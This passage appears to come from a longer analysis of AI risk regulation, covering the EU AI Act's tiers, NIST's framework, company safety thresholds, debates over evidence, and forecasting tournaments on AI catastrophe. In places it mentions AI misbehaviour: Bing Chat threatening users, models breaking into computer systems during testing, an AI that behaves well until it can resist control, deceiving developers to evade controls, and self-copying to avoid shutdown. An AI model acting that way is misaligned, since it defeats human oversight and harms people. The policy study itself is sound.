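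Rivalry with China explains less of the change in policy than politicians suggest. It was about as intense in 2023, when Biden required companies to report their tests, as in 2025, when Trump dropped the requirement. It better explains how far governments will go in restricting AI. Both Trump's guardrails and Amodei's slowdown are conditional on China not overtaking the United States.

These cases are few, and journalists and scholars remember the ones that caused an argument, so any pattern is tentative. Alarm seems to have affected the actions of presidents and agencies fastest, while laws took a year or more and came out weaker than their first drafts. There has also been a backlash, but the 2025 attempts to override state laws targeted actual and proposed regulation. They came during a lull in the warnings, so alarm was at most an indirect cause.

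In late 2023, soon after Biden's executive order on AI, some people who worried about AI risk were more optimistic. They expected governments to regulate AI substantially by default, and the rules to become stricter as models improved and public fear grew. Campaigners, they thought, could therefore stop worrying about whether regulation would come and concentrate on making it sensible.

The forecasters were right that governments would not ignore the subject. The EU and three American states now have laws on frontier AI, and the federal government controls the release of some models without such a law. But the forecasters had treated Biden's executive order as a clear sign of what was coming, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Models improved greatly in 2025 while federal policy became looser. The forecasters' more specific prediction, that the United States would probably require good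 tests for deception in the most powerful models by 2035, could still come true. They also feared that governments would adopt hasty, badly designed rules, and the licensing system Ball describes, whose requirements nobody could explain, is close to what they feared.

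## How risk-proportionate rules are meant to work

Part of Dean Ball's complaint about American licensing was that companies could not find out in advance what officials would require. Risk-proportionate governance is meant to prevent this by having legislators or companies decide beforehand which risks call for which precautions, then apply those decisions regardless of the public mood. The best-known attempts are the EU's AI Act, which is binding law; a voluntary procedure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the safety frameworks that AI companies write for their own most powerful models.

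### The EU's tiers

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which are p and L in the break-even rule. But a company seldom has to estimate either to learn its duties, because legislators have already sorted uses of AI into tiers.

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Practices with an unacceptable risk are illegal. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, for example, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. In the transparency tier, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at something it made. Everything else counts as minimal or no risk, and the Act adds almost nothing to the law that already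 applied.

Under *Article 6* of the European Union's amended AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body already has to check, as with many medical devices. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas that include education, employment, policing and border control. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can claim an exemption from Annex III if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons and register the system. Since July 2026 it no longer has to include a summary of those reasons in the register, though officials can still ask for the full assessment. Systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to judge things like reliability or performance at work, cannot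 be exempted.

General-purpose models don't fit these tiers, so the Act instead picks out those with "systemic risk", chiefly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The European Union's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take

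6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would be over. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. A provider above it can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

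### Classifying four systems

The first questions in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* are whether the software is an AI system and what its provider intends it to do. The remaining questions cover the risk tiers in order, starting with the strictest.

A modern spam filter counts as AI because it learns from examples which messages to block. The EU's AI Act doesn't ban it or include it among the high-risk uses in Annex III, and no product law requires an outside check. It also doesn't talk to people or generate anything. It therefore falls into the lowest tier, where the European Commission uses it as an example. The firms that make it and use it still have a general duty to help their staff understand AI, though the EU softened that duty in 2026.

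An online shop's chatbot falls in the transparency tier because it talks to people. Its provider has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Classification depends on what a system is used for. If a bank used the same chatbot to decide whether customers were creditworthy, it would become high-risk, because credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses.

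A tool that scores job applicants' CVs is also on the list, under employment. It is high-risk even if a human makes the final choice, because scoring applicants is profiling, which the exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover. The exemption would probably apply to software that only converts CVs into a common format.

A frontier model trained with 10²⁶ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Questions about use arise only when somebody builds the model into a product. If a recruitment firm builds its CV tool on the model, the developer has the duties tied to systemic risk, and the firm has the duties tied to the tool's use.

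| System | Result | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | General duty to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025 |
| Customer chatbot | Transparency | Tell customers it is AI, and mark generated content so that software can detect it | August 2026 (December 2026 for marking by systems already on sale) |
| CV-screening tool | High risk | Manage risks, check training data, keep documents and logs, allow human oversight, assess the tool before sale, monitor it afterwards, report serious incidents | December 2027 |
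| Frontier model | Systemic risk | Document the model, summarise its training data, adopt a copyright policy, notify the Commission, test for and reduce serious dangers, secure the model, report serious incidents | August 2025 |

The CV tool's date comes from a delay that the Commission proposed in 2025 and that became law through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Private firms' tools already on sale by that date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old screening tool for years, even though old tools are probably no fairer than new ones.

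### Whether the list stays in proportion

The EU AI Act is meant to limit over-reaction by leaving most AI alone and by making it hard to extend Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, in a panic. The Commission can add a use only if it is at least as risky as those already listed, and it wrote in its 2026 report that "technological novelty or public concern" is not enough. The Act is meant to limit under-reaction by putting duties into law before a crisis and by requiring the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year.

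For the first review, officials consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and examined 3,791 incidents recorded by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU law, and about 30% deserved a closer look. For instance, the Commission declined to add cameras that detect traffic offences, because a traffic fine intrudes on people less than a criminal case.

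The review found one likely gap, AI that makes sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. The EU banned such systems in July 2026, with effect from 2 December. The ban came quickly, but only partly because of the review. Parliament and the member states were already negotiating the amendments when the review came out in May, and many people had been outraged in January when users got Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress women in photographs.

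The review was less useful for harms that didn't fit the list. One member state and several other respondents worried about chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support. The Commission replied that most of these didn't fall under any listed use, and promised to monitor them. It can add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and it doesn't have to review those areas until August 2028. It also excluded hypothetical incidents from its detailed analysis, which makes sense when comparing everyday uses of AI but means the analysis will miss dangers that haven't yet caused harm.

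### NIST's four functions

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. No organisation has to use it, and it has no tiers. It is a structured risk assessment, a set procedure for identifying harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, and recording the reasons. NIST groups the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** managers decide who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
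- **Map:** staff describe what the system is for and whom it could affect, and estimate how likely and how large each effect is.
- **Measure:** they choose tests, run them, and record any risks they cannot measure.
- **Manage:** they decide whether to go ahead, then reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, starting with the most important.

An employer that wanted to use the CV tool might first name a manager with the power to switch it off. Mapping the tool's risks would show that the harm falls mostly on rejected applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected. Staff could then measure whether the tool rejects equally qualified men and women at different rates. If they found a gap, they might have the tool retrained, let it sort applications without rejecting any, or abandon it. They would repeat these steps as the tool and its users changed.

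An organisation can match its effort to the risk, so a spam filter might need only a single page of documentation. If a system presents catastrophic risks, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing it until they can manage those risks. NIST also warns that a risk that can't be measured isn't necessarily high or low, which is often forgotten both by people who find no evidence of danger and by people who assume the worst.

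The weakness of NIST's framework is that it leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance. A reckless company could follow all four functions and still release a dangerous system. Even a sensible company will mostly count its own losses, and if somebody uses its model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on other people. The company may therefore reject a precaution as too expensive even when the benefit to society would exceed the cost.

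Deciding which harms to map is also partly political. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Company safety frameworks set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of AI ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks started as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories to have one.

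OpenAI's version of April 2025, for example, aims to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tests models for abilities that could lead to such harm through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold for weapons if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. The next threshold, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development.

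Under risk-proportionate rules, a weak model can go on sale without delay, which limits over-reaction. A company also commits to safeguards before it has a finished product that it badly wants to sell, which should limit under-reaction. Another advantage is that staff only have to find out whether the model has a specific capability. People can accept the answer even if they disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

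Risk thresholds have sometimes led companies to add safeguards before they were sure a model had crossed them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. A company under commercial pressure would be most tempted to wait when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in both cases.

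But companies can also change their own thresholds. Eight days before it announced those safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that came with them, so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had some access to the systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracked. It also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

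Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its original policy, it had promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and no longer contained a general promise to stop alone. Instead, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That may well be correct, but the public most needs protection during a race, and that is when a promise that depends on what rivals do provides the least.

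The first frameworks involved a lot of guesswork, so a company would be foolish never to revise its thresholds. Timing is a reasonable test of whether a revision is self-serving, because a company has much more to gain from changing a threshold the week before a release than long before any of its models comes close to it. By this test, Anthropic's small change in 2025 looks worse than it would have a year earlier.

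### Lists and proxies

The EU defines risk as probability combined with severity, but legislators drew up Annex III by negotiation. A tool that screens a million applicants for a supermarket chain is in the same tier as one a small firm uses to fill a single post. The tiers also don't account for how much harm a duty would prevent (e) or what it would cost (C), which are both part of the break-even rule. A dangerous use can therefore be subject to a duty that costs a lot and achieves little.

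By using lists, the Act gives up some accuracy for predictability. A company can look up its duties without forecasting risk, and its competitors can't get lighter rules by submitting a more optimistic estimate. If every provider had to calculate its own p × L, regulators would spend much of their time disputing the numbers.

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for risk. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators end up with proxies such as computing power and model size because people use these models for everything from children's stories to legal documents, and these uses have only the technology in common. The resulting rules, in their view, are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They also doubt that testing the model itself can replace the proxy. Evaluators can compare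 a hiring tool's answers with known outcomes because it has a definite task, but a general-purpose model has no such task and may behave very differently once somebody has adapted it. They would rather regulate particular uses and their effects.

Computing power also becomes a worse proxy for ability over time. If developers needed half as much of it each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and escape the presumption. The European Commission has to update the threshold when such improvements make it outdated. But this would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus might therefore drop out of the category just because better models had appeared. The Commission expects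 the set of models to change partly because society may adapt to more advanced ones. That may happen fairly quickly with convincing fake videos, but it's hard to see how people would adapt to home-made viruses in a couple of years.

Regulating uses leaves a different gap, because it misses models that nobody has put to use. A rule about recruitment covers the CV tool but not the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into real computer systems during testing. The EU's AI Act may have a similar gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Providers must notify the Commission while they are developing a model with systemic risk, but their duties are less clear if they never intend to sell it. Several of the fears that Anthropic and OpenAI employees described to Axios in November 2026 were about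 such models.

### Harms that resist measurement

Even a regulator with unlimited access to a system may not know what to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude each other.

The CV tool shows why. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group are suitable but only 20 in the second. The tool accepts 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones from each group. It therefore accepts 40 suitable and 5 unsuitable people from the first group, and 16 suitable and 8 unsuitable people from the second.

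The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates. It is unfair if fairness means accepting equal shares of each group, because it accepts 45% of the first group and 24% of the second. It is also unfair if accepted applicants should be equally likely to be suitable in both groups, because 89% of those accepted from the first group are suitable, compared with 67% from the second. Changing the tool to satisfy one definition will usually violate another. An official has to choose a definition before measuring how biased the tool is, and collecting better data won't settle that choice between values.

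Misinformation raises a similar difficulty, since people can't agree on a consistent and apolitical test of what is misleading. Everyone would recognise human extinction, but there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, so even officials who accept Price's "big bang, low bar" principle can't easily tell how strict a rule to adopt.

### How much evidence to require

Some researchers answer that a government should have good evidence of a risk before committing to strict rules. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues made the case for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in July 2025. Some of them had worked on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom's expert group published a month earlier.

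Evidence matters partly because a rule based on a mistaken picture of the harm costs money, may prevent nothing, and can be difficult to repeal. Supporters therefore often ask about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do without it. If a chatbot's advice on making a poison is no better than what a search engine finds, restricting the chatbot will prevent very few poisonings. In a 2024 web article, Bommasani and a partly different group proposed a high standard of evidence for risks used to justify "highly committal" policies. This rule is itself proportionate, because it requires more evidence for stricter policies.

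Some supporters of risk-proportionate rules would regulate before anyone is harmed. The California report counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. On this view, a test showing that a model can help people make a virus could justify a rule before anyone has made a virus that way.

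Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had objected to the 2024 article and to politicians and investors who made similar arguments. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, so requiring a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically.

Evidence about AI risks can be biased in several ways. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to study than others. For example, a researcher can count a model's openly hostile statements about a group much more easily than its subtle associations. Harms that have never happened before have left no data. The companies that regulation would affect also pay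 for much of the research. A uniform standard of evidence therefore favours action on risks that are familiar, easy to measure and harmless to the industry's reputation.

Casper and colleagues use tobacco as their main historical example. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his testimony beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047 and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking and later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

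The tobacco example fits less well than it seems to, because the evidence was already strong when the doctor testified. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The example shows how an industry can hide behind a demand for evidence that already exists, but not that governments should act on thin evidence. Some people who ask for more evidence are stalling, but others are not.

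Casper and colleagues briefly mention a better example, the ozone layer. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage it, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978. Scientists didn't report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, so a government that waited for observed damage would have acted seven years later. However, the prediction rested on well-understood chemistry, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how an advanced AI will behave.

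### Rules that produce evidence first

The two sides disagree more about the principle than about what to do next. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these give regulators the information they need.

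They propose 15 such measures. Developers would register their most powerful models, assess the risks and let outsiders assess them too, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. By their count, the EU fully met nine of the 15 in February 2025, and the US federal government met one. The *Science* paper and the California report also favour transparency, outside testing and reports of harmful incidents.

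Process rules also make an imperfect proxy more tolerable. If a computing threshold wrongly catches a harmless and useful model, a ban could keep that model off the market, while a registration rule would only add some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues add that computing power or cost may be the only workable test until governments can evaluate models well themselves. This is a good reply to Wang and Barocas for registration but not for strict duties, as Casper and colleagues accept.

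Officials can use the break-even rule to estimate what evidence is worth. The earlier measure costs $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of loss if the disaster were otherwise going to happen, so it breaks even at a probability of 2%. Suppose officials think the probability of disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. The average is 2.75%, so adopting the measure at once has an expected net benefit of $0.75 billion. If a reporting rule would first reveal which probability was right, officials would adopt the measure only at 5%, for a net benefit of $3 billion. They expect that result half the time, so waiting for the evidence is worth $1.5 billion on average. The evidence is therefore worth up to $0.75 billion, far more than most reporting rules would cost.

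The calculation assumes that evidence arrives before the disaster. It also assumes that regulators can use reports to tell the two cases apart. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where small incidents usually come before big ones, but less so for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. A reporting rule might produce years of reassuring reports about such an AI while the danger remained.

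Proportionate rules can also limit over-reaction, as a case from food safety shows. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on the sweetener saccharin after rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label and more research. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000. The label probably frightened some people needlessly, but a ban would have been a worse mistake.

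Disclosure rules can still fail if companies have reasons not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues cite standard legal advice that firms should avoid writing dangers down, since an opposing lawyer may find the document. They want to make documentation compulsory and let courts compare one developer's records with another's, so that careful firms set the standard. This could encourage better work, but it could also encourage a developer to run only tests it expects to pass, unless the rule specifies the tests or an outsider chooses them. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration practically negligible, and they're probably right, but an outside assessment of a frontier model takes skilled people, time and access to valuable secrets.

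What developers must report depends on how the rules define an incident. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. If a model breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody, its developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

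Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes and near misses, because fatal crashes are too rare for people to learn from them quickly enough. A similar rule for AI would cover escapes from testing environments, disabled safeguards and thefts of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Regulators would receive many trivial reports, but they could learn how often models come close to causing a catastrophe before one happens.

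## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement

A rule that gets stricter as risk rises is only as good as the estimate of the risk, and estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Some researchers hoped that the most alarmed and the most complacent people would move closer together if they wrote down their probabilities, read each other's reasons and could win prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, has been testing this idea since 2022.

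Whether such a procedure moderates people's views depends on what moderation means. It could mean convergence, where estimates move closer together, accuracy, or civility, where people describe an opponent's view fairly but still reject it. Estimates can become more accurate without converging, and if one side was right from the start, meeting in the middle makes its estimate less accurate.

### Four months of persuasion

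From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists whose short-range predictions have proved unusually accurate. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers from think tanks.

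Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive written arguments. A correct prediction of human extinction could not be rewarded, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

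The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. The organisers had expected the two groups to converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

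Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants would be. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because someone who expects AI to be harmless until it overtakes humans, and disastrous afterwards, would make the same forecasts. The believers could also have misjudged the other participants without misjudging AI.

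The choice of participants may also explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### The search for cruxes

In July 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the tournament had been a fair test, because many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before and had dozens of other questions to answer. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive project that April and May. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

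The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

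Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had a reading list about AI risk and three question sessions with experts on the subject. So the project was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would.

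The participants were looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. Every fortnight the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent ten minutes on each. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four questions.

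The organisers scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer would be expected to change a person's belief. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event happening by 2030 at 20%. If the event happened, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, it would rise to 29.7%.

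Mathematicians usually measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.81 when p is 25%. Once she knew the answer, her uncertainty would on average be

0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297) = 0.77

so the answer would remove about 5% of it. An oracle who told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. A drop from 25% to 6.2% sounds dramatic, but she considers it unlikely, and the more probable answer would barely change her mind. For at least half the people in each group, the best crux was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

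A second score, the value of discrimination, measured how much an answer was expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned. But the answer was expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

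Several commonly debated topics were poor cruxes, including AI's near-term effect on the economy and progress in many AI abilities. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI systems that actually sought power and did harm, so evidence that answered one group's doubts would often not persuade the other.

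### How far the estimates moved

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, eight weeks later | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
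| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that the sceptics moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Their opponents' arguments had little influence on three of the six, who said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

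Those three revisions create a problem for anyone basing policy on forecasts. A forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about how people will respond, so public alarm can lower it. If a government then relaxed its precautions because the forecast had fallen, the forecast would have to rise again. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the risk separately with and without a particular policy, which is also closer to what the break-even rule requires.

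Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups understood each other, since both could summarise the opposing arguments well. They also found that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably overtake humans at most mental work this century. They disagreed about how soon it would be far ahead in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

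These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and it is hard to imagine an event before 2030 that would show which one suits AI better. For each group, one highly informative crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because trusted peers would do so only if they had learned something important, but they allow that people may also follow their friends regardless of the evidence.

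Adversarial collaborations normally end without full agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its own theory applied. Unlike people who disagree about human extinction, though, these scholars could usually run an experiment together.

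The project's discussions were mostly civil. Moderators stepped in only a few times when exchanges became combative, and people who were more than 20 percentage points apart kept talking for two months. But the participants were volunteers chosen partly for being good collaborators, so politicians or people arguing on X would probably behave worse.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as a sign that even some sceptics take the danger seriously.

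The organisers changed the period and the outcomes together, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the agreement. The two groups also agreed about something neither has shown any skill in predicting. Most of the evidence that forecasters are accurate comes from questions that resolve within two years. Timing matters a great deal to policy because governments can safely learn more before accepting large costs if most of the danger lies after 2100, but not if it lies before 2045.

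Still, the sceptics were less complacent than one might infer from their 0.12% forecast. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance. By the break-even rule, this is true of only some policies. The $2 billion measure from the earlier example breaks even at 0.002% against a $500 trillion loss, so both groups should want it. If it cost $1 trillion, it would break even at 1%, and the two groups should disagree. People with very different forecasts could therefore agree on model testing and incident reports without changing those forecasts, but they would have to resolve more of their disagreement before they could agree on a long pause.

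### How the short-range forecasts fared

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* that participants had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
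|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on climate technology. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts were also further off about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but too optimistic for climate technology.

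Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a practical reason to ask many people even if they never agree.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was. A superforecaster's good record is therefore little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and the experts' better forecasts about mathematics tests don't show that their 3% is right. The AI results do matter to part of the dispute, because the sceptics' low estimates relied partly on expecting slow progress. Somebody who gave a 2.3% chance to what AI did in 2025 has some reason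 to expect AI to far exceed humans sooner than they had thought. But better test scores are very little evidence of how such an AI would behave.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What experts forecast in 2026

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its estimates are now dated. The institute has since started a three-year series of surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public.

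In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Experts gave one forecast for a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a future in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecast alongside those of four leading AI models.

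| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 5% estimate for 2100 is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave for a similar question in 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The newer panel consists of different people, and the earlier one included career existential-risk researchers. The newer survey also closed before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the company heads' call for a slowdown.

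Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. In opinion polls, the public usually sounds more worried about AI than experts do, yet here they thought a specific disaster much less likely. They may dislike AI for reasons other than accidents, or they may be unused to giving probabilities.

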